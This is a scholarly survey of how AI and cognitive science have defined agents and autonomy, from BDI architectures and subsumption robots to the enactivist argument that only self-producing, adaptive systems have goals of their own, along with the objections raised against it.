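The formal theory behind this cycle begins with a decision tree, in which some branches are choices for the agent and others depend on chance. Rao and Georgeff remove the chance points by making a separate copy of the tree for each way that chance could turn out. Each copy is a possible world that contains only choices. For an aircraft agent, each possible wind speed at a waypoint gives one world, whose branches are the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. The worlds that the agent considers possible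 represent its beliefs. Its desires are the paths in these worlds that meet the assigned arrival time, and its intentions are the best of those paths, judged by fuel consumption and similar criteria.

Agents can differ in how firmly they hold to an intention. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the intention. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs overturn the intention, and an open-minded agent also lets new desires overturn it. The OASIS agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its sequence until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time, so it did not work out a new one when the wind changed but every landing time was still achievable.

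This is a substantial form of behavioural autonomy. A thermostat has one response to each temperature, whereas an OASIS agent can respond to the same wind report in different ways, depending on its existing commitments. But its builders supplied the desires, the plans and the degree of commitment. They also left out of the plan library ways of arriving on time that waste fuel, such as flying low at full speed, so the agent never had to choose between punctuality and economy. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021), in *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, point out that the model does not generate plans, which come from human planners or a separate planning program. Rao and Georgeff saw it as a strength that the people who write the plans could easily change them. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less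 than a day.

They also warn that slow reasoning would destroy the reactivity "essential to an agent's survival". This fits an animal better than OASIS, where a slow agent would have delayed an aircraft but kept running. The architecture worked even though an agent's survival did not depend on its performance, and *BDI Agent Architectures*, a later survey, describes the model as the basis of much research on autonomous agents over 30 years.

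### What the textbooks called an agent

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system that is autonomous, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Autonomous here means that it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. In the stronger sense, designers also describe or build the agent using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief and intention, as Rao and Georgeff did.

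Wooldridge and Jennings defend such language with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything fits this definition. Even a light switch could count as an agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants it to, but this description adds nothing to an account of the wiring. Attributing beliefs becomes worthwhile when a system is too complicated to predict in simpler ways. By this standard, a goal is part of a useful description of a system, and Maturana and Varela see purposes the same way. Agent researchers nevertheless built systems around goals.

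Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It treats autonomy separately, as the extent to which a system's own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. This criterion concerns where a system's model comes from, but not where its goals come from. A robot that learned its own map would become more autonomous even if its designer still decided what counted as success.

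Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that the textbook's definition of an agent covers every program, if input counts as sensing and output as acting. They defined an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally influence its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that corrects a text while the user types might qualify. A bacterium and a thermostat do qualify, which they accept as a risk of having a definition.

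For Franklin and Graesser (1997), an agenda is an agent's "own" if the agent acts on it, regardless of where the agenda came from. They state that an agent may satisfy drives that evolved or pursue goals "designed in by some other agent". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, later complained that most definitions from this period rely on notions such as perception, action and goal without explaining them. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, one must first decide whether switching a heater on is an action, and the definitions don't explain how to do that.

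### Castelfranchi: accepting a goal for a reason

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whom Wooldridge and Jennings cite for their definition of autonomy, thought autonomy required more than independence. He treats it as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone or something, with respect to a certain goal and in a certain context. He separates executive autonomy, which is freedom in how to achieve a goal, from motivational autonomy, which requires an agent to have goals of its own. An OASIS agent has a good deal of executive autonomy, but Rao and Georgeff describe no way for it to refuse a landing time because having one serves none of its own goals.

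An agent with motivational autonomy can still work for others. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines goal adoption as follows, where x is the agent, y is someone else and p is the state that y wants:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p)))

In words, x has the goal p relative to its belief that y has that goal, and drops the goal if it stops believing this. The agent also needs a motive for adopting the goal. Castelfranchi uses Adam Smith's example of the baker, who provides his customer's dinner out of self-interest. In Castelfranchi's theory of the 1990s, an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only when this serves a goal it already has. According to the 2011 lecture, an agent may in rare cases adopt a goal altruistically, with no further personal advantage, and "autonomous" does not mean "selfish".

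An agent's first goals cannot pass this test, because there are no earlier goals for them to serve. Castelfranchi says they are given. He lists both evolution and design as sources of inborn goals, with learning, adoption and reasoning adding others later. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a robot's goals merely because they came from outside it, since a baby's hunger also came from outside, through evolution.

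The reply runs into a problem, however, if an engineer gives a robot one inborn goal, to please its owner. Every order from the owner then serves a goal the robot already has, so the robot adopts each one for a reason of its own, as the baker does. Because his theory is relational, Castelfranchi could say that the robot is autonomous from strangers but not from its owner. But the robot accepts goals in the same way in both cases. The difference comes from the content of the first goal and who put it there, and the adoption rule covers neither.

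### Luck and d'Inverno: goals from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, deal with the first goals directly. They use Z, a notation for specifying software with set theory, to define three kinds of entity, each a special case of the one before:

- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions of which it is capable.
- An agent is an object with a set of goals that is not empty, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about.
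- An autonomous agent is an agent with a set of motivations that is not empty.

Luck and d'Inverno count anything that serves someone's goal as an agent. A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, and becomes a mere object again when nobody has a use for it. Such agents depend on others for their goals. If those others also got their goals from someone else, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno include agents that generate their own goals.

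Autonomous agents generate their goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that do not derive from anything further. Greed, for example, can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, although greed itself does not describe a state of the world. In the formal model, an agent's next actions depend on its goals, perceptions and environment. An autonomous agent's actions also depend on its motivations, so the same goals in the same situation can lead to different behaviour.

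Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping up its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres. When its battery runs low, it may replace these with a goal of recharging, and when it risks overheating, it can generate a goal of pausing. They conclude that the robot is autonomous because nobody imposes its goals.

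Unlike a robot with a fixed task list, the robot in the example can put its own upkeep ahead of the job. But the motivation called "achievement" is the factory's purpose. A programmer could take a robot with the fixed goal of attaching tyres, add a motivation that produces this goal, and so make it an autonomous agent without changing anything it does. The specification allows this because it introduces motivations as a basic type, which in Z leaves their nature open, and requires only that there be at least one. Luck and d'Inverno admit that they have not explained how motivations generate goals. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, written later with Steve Munroe, they suggest treating an agent's motivations as a fixed and innate range whose strengths vary. Hunger, for example, grows when the agent goes without food.

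The short note *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* answers the complaint about the factory. It argues that an autonomous agent, by definition, cannot be controlled from outside, but that a designer can give it motivations that guide its behaviour through "internal imposition", which places control inside the agent. This position is coherent and treats animals and robots alike. However, it stops the regress by declaring that motivations do not come from other goals, which does not explain why a low battery should matter to the robot. Enactivists later raised that objection against built-in value modules in general.

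### Robots without a world model

Rodney Brooks rejected most of this machinery. Classical robots built a detailed internal model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then moved, but by then the surroundings had often changed. Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that a robot should sense it directly instead of storing a description of it. He built his robots in layers, which he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensing to action for one task, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and higher layers can override lower ones.

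Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected drink cans from offices. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes how its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Once the hand had closed, the arm pulled back, whether Herbert had found the can or a person had handed it over. No part of the robot represented a plan to fetch a can. The sequence arose because each movement changed what the sensors detected next.

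Herbert is good evidence that flexible behaviour does not require an explicit world model, let alone one that the system made itself. It is no evidence that the robot had goals of its own, because its builders decided that it should collect cans, divided the job into layers and settled which layer would prevail. *Modeling the mental activity of an autonomous agent* describes robots of this type as selecting behaviours by fixed rules, driven by outside stimuli rather than by their own goals, which are at most implicit. By Castelfranchi's standard this makes them less autonomous than a BDI agent, since he wanted behaviour to depend on internal goals and on anticipating what is not yet there. People chose the goals for both Herbert and BDI agents, although a BDI agent's designer lists them explicitly and Herbert's were implicit in its wiring. Engineers later built systems that learn a world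 model from data, but people still set their goals.

It is also unclear what counts as one agent in Herbert. Franklin and Graesser observe that each of the robot's layers senses, acts and pursues a task over time, so each meets their definition of an autonomous agent, and together the layers form a multi-agent system that controls the robot. Their definition gives no reason to treat any one layer, or the whole robot, as the real individual. A constitutive theorist would say that a definition of autonomy should settle this question first.

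### Systems that make their own laws

Some researchers close to robotics thought their field used the word "autonomy" too loosely. In a 1995 paper on when robots are intelligent autonomous agents, Luc Steels adopted Tim Smithers's contrast between automatic and autonomous systems, which, like Varela's contrast, relies on the literal sense of "autonomy". An automatic system steers itself along a path set by someone else and corrects for disturbances, while an autonomous system also makes the laws by which it steers. As *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* summarises Steels, an autonomous system must be able to form and adapt its behaviour while operating in its environment. By this standard, traditional AI systems and most robots are only automatic, because their designers still control them.

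The demand that an agent make its own laws could mean that it must find new ways to behave, as Ashby's homeostat did and learning machines do. It could also mean that the agent must decide what its behaviour is for, which rules out the homeostat and any machine that learns to satisfy a fixed measure of success. In a 1997 article on autonomy in robots, Smithers leaned towards this second, more demanding reading and tied self-law-making to self-identity. But his practical argument supports only the first. He thought robots would need to make their own laws because they would keep meeting new situations in the everyday world, which is a reason to build robots that learn, whoever sets their goals.

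Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Froese and colleagues quote her 1996 view that it "has several dimensions, and many gradations". She wrote that autonomy increases the more an individual's behaviour is directed by inner mechanisms, provided that the individual generated these mechanisms itself, that they respond to the particular situation, and that wider concerns can modify them. An OASIS agent would do well on responding to the situation, moderately on modification, since it can drop its intentions, and badly on having generated its own mechanisms. Boden would give such a partial case some credit, whereas Varela gave none to a partly autopoietic system, but she offered no way to measure the dimensions or weigh them against each other.

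Varela addressed the robot builders in an introduction, written with Paul Bourgine, to *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* (1992), the proceedings of the first European Conference on Artificial Life. Froese and colleagues find in it a view that Varela stated more fully in 1997 as two linked propositions: an organism is fundamentally a process that constitutes an identity, and this identity provides the point of reference for its interactions with the world. If he was right, what matters to a system depends on how it comes to be one system, and Luck and d'Inverno began in the wrong place when they took a finished object and added goals and then motivations. The propositions still do not supply the premise missing from the 1972 theory, that the cell's own continuation is a goal for it.

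## The argument that only a self-producing system has goals of its own (2002–2009)

In 1972 Maturana and Varela treated a cell's aims as something an observer adds to the description. Varela had changed his mind by 2002, when he and Weber wrote that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". They claimed that a system that makes itself has a purpose of its own, which is to maintain its identity. Over the next seven years several researchers, many of them at the University of Sussex, used this claim as a premise in an argument about machines. They concluded that a robot, however well it performs, has no goals of its own unless it generates and sustains its own identity.

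### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs through several papers, and different authors supply different parts. Put together, it goes as follows.

1. A system follows laws of its own, and so has goals of its own, only if its identity as a distinct system is its own.
2. Its identity is its own only if it consists of precarious processes that sustain one another.
3. In such a system, norms come from what the identity needs in order to continue. Whatever helps it continue is good for the system, and whatever threatens it is bad.
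4. Therefore, a goal or value module that a designer adds to a system without such an identity is not the system's own.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 adds an account of where a self-sustaining system gets its goals.

In Premise 1, "autonomy" has its literal meaning of setting one's own laws. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, argue that if a designer has fully specified what a system is, and the system cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, it can follow only the laws contained in its design. A robot that learns to walk by trial and error may find a gait that nobody foresaw, but its designer wrote the learning rule and decided what counts as walking, so at some level the robot still meets a limit that someone else set. Organisms have limits too, but Di Paolo and Iizuka hold that an organism's own activity partly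 produces these limits and can therefore shift them.

Barandiaran and colleagues support premise 2 with an argument from Jonas. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but what counts as part of the clock depends on the people who use it to tell the time. Those people must already be individuals to give the clock its identity. If their identity depended on another observer, and that observer's on another, the explanation would never end. Some things must therefore be individuals without anyone classing them as such. Organisms are the obvious candidates, because they keep regenerating themselves and their boundaries.

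Di Paolo and Iizuka define an autonomous system more generally, as processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions", where identity requires operational closure. They illustrate closure with an autocatalytic cycle, a set of chemical reactions that keeps itself going as long as it has supplies. Any given reaction either belongs to the cycle or does not. But such a cycle has no self-built body, and they doubt that one can speak consistently of its behaviour or agency, so they think their definition may need refining.

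Weber and Varela supply premise 3. They find two kinds of purpose in even the simplest cell. The first is to maintain its identity, and the second, which grows out of the first, is to make sense of its surroundings. Sugar becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going. Whatever affects the cell's upkeep acquires a value for it, in the basic form of attraction or rejection, while most of what happens nearby makes no difference to it. They therefore distinguish the cell's environment, meaning the physical impacts it receives, from its world, meaning the environment as the cell evaluates it. The two can differ greatly. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a scientist sees *E. coli* moving through space, but the bacterium has access only to rises and falls in the concentration of one chemical.

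Weber and Varela and Barandiaran and colleagues give different reasons for saying that a cell has a purpose, and not just that some chemicals keep it going. Weber and Varela appeal to experience. They argue that people know from their own case what it is to want to go on existing, and recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent. Barandiaran and colleagues argue, without appealing to feeling, that a cell can fail to recover from a disturbance, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The cell's processes will run down unless it does certain things, so on their view it ought to do those things for its own sake, whatever an observer wants from it.

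### Why adding a value module does not help

Roboticists had a simpler way to give a machine goals, which was to add a component that represented its needs. Pfeifer and his colleagues included such a "value principle" in their rules for designing robots, and in one example Parisi gave a robot two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, accept that these inputs help to produce the robot's behaviour but deny that the robot wants to drink. In their view, a value module only complicates the function that turns sensor readings into movements, and if a robot with a simpler function cares about nothing, the added complexity doesn't make it care.

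Froese and Ziemke adapt an objection that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made to classical AI. A program that stores facts about the world needs some way to tell which facts matter. Adding facts about relevance doesn't help, because nothing makes those facts matter to the program either. Froese and Ziemke argue that a numerical signal labelled "thirst" has the same problem, because only the people who read the label know what it means.

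Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed that a system is cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that satisfy a viability constraint. A hypothetical robot that moves about on a table without falling off would meet their definition. Froese and Ziemke imagine that the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. By the proposed definition, the robot would stop being cognitive as soon as it crossed the middle, though crossing makes no difference to the robot. The experimenter's rule therefore cannot give the robot a perspective. The example is less convincing for the original constraint, since a fall could break the robot. To show that this constraint doesn't give the robot a perspective either, Froese and Ziemke need Jonas's point that a robot, unlike an organism, does not have to do anything in order to exist.

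This objection also applies to Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot, whose motivations included "hunger" and "self-preservation". Its designers could have replaced the low-battery signal with a signal for the day of the week, and the robot would have acted on that just as persistently. It would have stopped working when its battery ran out, but it would still have been the same robot.

### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

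Weber and Varela inferred directly from a system's self-production that some things in its world attract it and others repel it. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found that this does not follow. As Froese and Ziemke explain it, because autopoiesis is all or nothing, it provides only one crude norm, by which everything that does not destroy the system is equally good. An event that does destroy the system cannot be bad for it afterwards, because there is no system left. The definition of autopoiesis does not distinguish a well-fed cell from one that is slowly starving, or require a cell to do anything about the difference.

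A merely autopoietic cell can still be robust, in that it tolerates disturbances that leave it within its range of viability. Di Paolo treats this range as a finite set with a boundary that may change over time. Robustness means only that the cell happens to remain inside. Adaptivity requires the cell to treat its situation differently depending on where it is heading. In the definition that Froese and Ziemke quote, an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so that, when it is close enough to the boundary:

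1. it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts on them accordingly;
2. as a result, it turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones or brings them closer to being safe, so that it does not reach the boundary while still moving outwards.

Suppose a cell dies when its energy store *x* falls below a minimum *m*. Autopoiesis requires only that *x* stay above *m*. An adaptive cell also responds to the direction of change. When *x* is a little above *m* and falling (d*x*/d*t* < 0), the cell slows or reverses the fall, for example by swimming elsewhere or using less energy.

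Froese and Ziemke argue that the cell can gauge a threat by registering its own effort. A more serious threat requires more regulation, so the amount of regulation needed can serve as a measure of the danger. The cell therefore does not have to know where its boundary lies, which would require a view of itself from outside.

With adaptivity, things can be better or worse for a system while it is still alive. For example, a falling sugar concentration can be bad for a bacterium long before it starves. Froese and Ziemke therefore hold that constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic goals, and that both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for sense-making, the activity by which a system evaluates its situation in relation to its needs. They do not claim that the two together are enough for an agent with intentions.

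This was a substantial revision. Di Paolo and Thompson later described such developments as extensions of the autopoietic framework and "perhaps even departures" from it. Bich and Arnellos agreed with other critics that the original theory was too abstract to explain everything it set out to explain. The revision also carries a risk for the argument, because engineers can build a device that detects when its battery is running low and acts before it runs out. Adaptivity alone therefore does not separate organisms from robots, and that distinction still depends entirely on the self-produced identity.

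### Agency as individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They began with a description that they expected almost everyone to accept, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality**: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line.
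- **Interactional asymmetry**: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity**: the system regulates this activity by norms that it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Asymmetry proved the hardest to state. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its flight with tiny movements. It is also hard to identify actions by looking for statistical evidence that changes in the agent precede and predict changes in its surroundings. Diving off a cliff is an action and slipping off is not, but the body moves in almost the same way in both cases, with a physical difference only for a split second at the start.

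Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, that an agent can change the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. They express it in three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions and constraints on how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the change in each state depends on both states. The asymmetry comes from the third, in which a change in some of the conditions, *p*, depends on the agent's state and not on the environment's.

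Before the dive, the diver's body interacts with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in *S*, removes that condition, after which the first two equations describe a falling body. The third equation applies only during the interval *T*, because an agent need not always be altering its situation. The result also depends on the rest of *Q*, since the same muscle movements ten metres from the edge would have produced a small hop.

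Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the asymmetry may depend partly on how the modeller writes the model, because she can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as one more variable within it. They would prefer a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to any set of equations without knowing what the variables stand for, but they have not found one.

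They tested the three conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

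The gas has no identity apart from the container that someone put it in. In osmosis, water or dissolved molecules cross the cell's membrane by ordinary physics. This may benefit the cell, but the cell's organisation does not cause it. The tremor starts in the patient's body, which also provides the energy, but none of the body's norms govern the movement. The kitten needs warmth to survive, so its own organisation sets the norm, but its mother keeps it warm. The bacterium passes because it moves itself and what it moves towards depends on what its metabolism needs.

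The full definition describes an agent whose organisation would meet all three conditions. Such an agent is an operationally closed network of precarious processes that depends on its environment and adaptively changes its interaction with that environment. A change is adaptive if it helps to maintain "some of the processes" that constitute the system, even if it does not help the whole organism survive.

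The definition does not mention metabolism either. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits, provided they sustain one another and would fade if separated. Barandiaran and colleagues say that all living systems that have to regulate their interactions count as agents, but that other things might count too. Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise thought that artificial autonomy might not require a fully autopoietic machine. In principle, a robot with a factory-made body could become an agent at the level of its behaviour, and later researchers built simulated robots with this in mind.

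With this concession, the argument no longer shows that a robot must build its own casing to have goals. It still implies that a robot that only optimises a function fixed by someone else has no goals of its own, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat such systems as models of agency.

### Two principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke derived two design principles from the requirements of constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. The first is that the system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. The second is that it must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint.

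A roboticist normally designs an agent to behave as desired in an environment. Froese and Ziemke ask her instead to design an environment in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves as desired, a task they call the hard problem of enactive AI. Artificial evolution does not solve this problem, because the experimenter still decides beforehand what counts as an individual. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly describe the task as providing the materials and conditions in which an autonomous identity can constitute itself. Both pairs therefore treat building an autonomous system as difficult but not contradictory.

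Froese and Ziemke also predict a practical benefit, which is that autopoietic systems would be robust throughout. An ordinary regulator, such as one that keeps a robot's temperature steady, does not protect itself, so the robot overheats if the regulator fails. An autopoietic system keeps its whole organisation constant, including whatever does the regulating. This robustness is plausible for a cell, which replaces its damaged proteins, but Froese and Ziemke only propose it and give no artificial example.

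They deliberately leave the second principle open. A researcher can study adaptivity by imposing a viability constraint from outside, such as a limit on the activity of a simulated neuron. The constraint does not belong to the system, but the study can still show how regulation works. Only a system that satisfied both principles would have a perspective of its own. They treat simulations as tools for understanding natural agents and do not claim that simulating an agent creates one.

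### Organisms also get their goals from outside

Castelfranchi held that an agent's first goals are given to it by evolution or by a designer. Kittens' need for warmth came from evolution, and children get many of their ambitions from parents and teachers. If a goal that comes from outside cannot be a system's own, then on this view no organism has goals of its own either.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say that a self-defined identity does not arise in isolation, and that development and evolution may depend heavily on other agents. They also accept that some norms, such as social ones, originate partly outside the individual. Such norms become the individual's own when she internalises them and acts on them, and when success or failure affects her, for example by changing her standing in a community. A person who learned from her parents to keep promises can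 lose friends if she breaks a promise.

This is a good reply, but accepting it means accepting that a goal can be a system's own regardless of who supplied it, as long as the system now sustains it and has something at stake. A delivery robot's goal is then not its own because nothing the robot needs depends on delivering, rather than because an engineer chose the task. If a chemist designed a cell from scratch, including its preference for one sugar over another, the preference would belong to the cell once the cell was maintaining itself.

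The comparison with a railway track looks weaker as a result. A bacterium did not choose its genes, and they limit what it can sense and do, much as a program limits a robot. Weber and Varela would answer that genes do nothing by themselves, because the living cell interprets them according to its current needs. Di Paolo and Iizuka would add that organisms set their own limits only in part. But a learning robot also changes some of its own limits, since what it has already learned affects what it can learn next. If there is a sharp line between the robot and the bacterium, it has to be that the bacterium keeps rebuilding itself, not how much each can alter the rules it follows.

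Premise 1 therefore needs an independent reason why only something that sustains its own identity can have goals of its own. A defender of motivational autonomy would deny this premise and say that a goal belongs to an agent if it fits with the agent's other goals and the agent can drop it for a reason. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that a meaningful perspective does not logically have to rest on a precarious, metabolic existence. They ask readers to judge the claim that it does by how well it holds the theory together. Someone can therefore grant that a bacterium has goals because it sustains itself and still think that a different kind of system could have goals for a different reason.

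### Who decides where the system ends?

The regress argument for premise 2 shows at most that some individuals exist without an observer to define them, not that these individuals must be self-sustaining. Anyone who thinks a pebble is one thing whether or not somebody looks at it can already stop the regress. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the physical forces that hold a thing together, but they think these forces do not settle what belongs to the thing as a thing of that kind. This is convincing for clocks, whose kind depends on a use, but less so for pebbles.

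In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* (2014), the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins doubted that even an organism's agency is independent of the observer. He gives the example of a kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm. If the system under study is the kitten, the movement comes from outside it. If the system is the whole family of cats, the movement comes from inside and serves the family's needs, and the family seems to be an agent. Whether there is an agent would then depend on how the observer frames the scene.

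Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the family fails the closure test. The kitten could not live without its mother, but she could live without it, so the dependence runs mostly one way and the network is not closed. An observer cannot close it by choosing a wider boundary. Cummins grants in a note that the family may be a poor candidate. His general point still holds, because enactivists themselves find autonomous systems at many levels, from cells to social groups. Where several closed networks overlap, the definition allows several agents and does not determine which of them performed a given action.

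Cummins makes a similar complaint about the tremor. Barandiaran and colleagues attribute it sometimes to the body and sometimes to the person, but he traces it to a smaller subsystem that has slipped from a steady state into an oscillation. He compares it to a male praying mantis, which can continue its mating movements after losing its head. If he is right, the tremor fails to be an action because the patient as a whole is not its source, rather than because it violates a norm. The verdict in the table would stay the same for a different reason, which suggests that the conditions are harder to apply separately than they appear in the table.

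Cummins also finds the account of asymmetry circular, because it describes an agent as a system "capable of engaging in some modulations", and to engage in something is already to act. The formal definition avoids this circularity by defining modulation as a change in the constraints that depends on the system. But this definition also covers many changes that nobody would call actions, so the condition of adaptivity has to exclude them.

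Cummins's most serious objection concerns the bacterium. As enactivists usually describe it, it has a sensor, a means of moving, and a rule that makes it change direction more or less often depending on whether the concentration is rising. An engineer could build a device with all three. Cummins says that nothing in the mechanism justifies calling it an agent, and that there is no test for telling an intrinsic goal from an imposed one by looking at behaviour. A constitutive theorist can agree about the behaviour and ask instead whether the swimming helps to maintain the parts that produce it, which is true of the bacterium and false of the engineer's copy. An experiment could detect this difference, but it would show only a pattern of dependence. Inferring a goal from that pattern requires premise 3.

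### Goals that do not serve survival

If norms come from what a system needs in order to continue, it is puzzling that organisms so often pursue things that harm them. People smoke, climb dangerous mountains and go on hunger strike. Di Paolo and Iizuka mention moths that fly to a candle flame, and they classify this behaviour as compulsive and possibly pathological. That description may fit moths, but it does not fit a hunger striker who may have thought very carefully about her goal.

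Ordinary goals raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a man who puts down what he is reading and looks around aimlessly. A car horn makes him glance out of the window, he notices that the garden needs work, and he goes out to do it. They use the example to argue that autonomous agents alternate between being absorbed in a task and being open enough that a trivial event can start a new one. The description is perceptive, but no plausible account of the man's metabolism would explain why he has the goal of tidying a garden.

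Enactivists reply that an organism contains more than one self-sustaining network. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that behaviour can maintain habits, coherence or psychological stability as well as the body, so their definition requires an action to support only some of the processes that make up the agent. Smoking damages the lungs but maintains the habit of smoking, and a hunger strike may preserve a person's commitments while damaging her health. Weber and Varela make a similar point by quoting Jonas, who thought that mere permanence cannot be the point of life and that one always has to ask what endures.

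The reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Almost any behaviour that people repeat helps to sustain some pattern, if only the pattern of repeating it. Unless someone can identify the networks before observing the agent's behaviour, the claim that the agent acts to maintain itself will fit every action equally well. The wider notion also makes it easier for a robot to qualify, since a control pattern that keeps re-establishing itself might count as a habit.

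Needing something may also not be enough for having a goal. A flame needs fuel and oxygen to keep burning, and its processes support one another, because the heat releases fuel vapour that burns and produces more heat. Cummins counts flames and tornadoes as autonomous but not as agents. Di Paolo can explain why flames are not agents, because a flame does not detect that it is running out of fuel and does nothing to prevent it. But if he is right, being precarious and self-sustaining is not enough to make something good or bad for a system in any interesting sense, and adaptivity explains much of what Weber and Varela had attributed to self-production.

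Barrett, in a conference abstract on enactive views of value, asks whether even adaptivity is enough. The theory may have restored genuine purposes to biology, or it may only offer a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have them. Appealing to experience is unlikely to settle this. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in 2016 that reading human striving into other organisms is anthropomorphism. People also readily see striving in a robot that struggles to get up after a fall, so if that impression is evidence that a bacterium strives, a constitutive theorist has to explain why the robot is different. On a related problem, Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they did not know how a system could be sensitive to norms that depend on its whole organisation and are not recorded in any one place.

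### Controllers inside the system

Barandiaran and colleagues explain in a note why a value module inside a robot still supplies its goals from outside. If a subsystem regulates the rest by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the agent, then the agent has no influence over it, and it acts on the agent as an external constraint. They conclude that adaptive regulation has to emerge from the system as a whole and cannot be the job of a central controller. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly object to theories in which an animal obeys its drives, because the animal would still be following orders, even if they came from inside it.

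Other theorists of biological autonomy describe organisms differently. In a 2016 paper, Leonardo Bich and colleagues argued that biological regulation in the strict sense requires a dedicated subsystem whose activity is partly decoupled from the processes that build and maintain the cell. Their examples include the genetic switch that lets *E. coli* make enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is available, and the sensing system that steers a swimming bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues use the swimming bacterium as their model of agency, but it would not qualify as an agent if dedicated regulators were always external constraints.

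The two views are compatible if the note is read narrowly, as an objection only to regulators that do not respond to the agent's condition. The objection would then not apply to the bacterium, which makes and repairs its own regulators and depends on them in turn. Later accounts analyse such mutual dependence as closure of constraints. On this reading, a regulator is part of the agent because the rest of the system produces and maintains it. Barandiaran and colleagues had already listed reflexes as an unsolved case, because a reflex works independently of the rest of the organism but still serves it well.

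The narrow reading weakens the objection that a value module is a separate component for monitoring a robot's needs, since cells have such components too. It leaves intact the objection that the robot's activity, unlike a cell's, does nothing to build or repair the component. For a constitutive theorist, a hunger module would belong to the robot if the robot's own processes maintained it and would themselves run down without it.

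### From robots to causes

The position's claims about causation have since become more ambitious. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human beings. He holds that autonomous systems produce a distinct form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. He presents this as a middle way between dualism, which places minds outside the physical world, and reductionism, which holds that physics explains everything.

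Barandiaran opens by comparing two ways of moving millions of people to another country. A whispered word can start an invasion or a wave of tourism with about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy. Pushing the same people there by external force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. He thinks a difference this large needs an explanation, and that the explanation has to mention reasons, such as that the destination is warmer.

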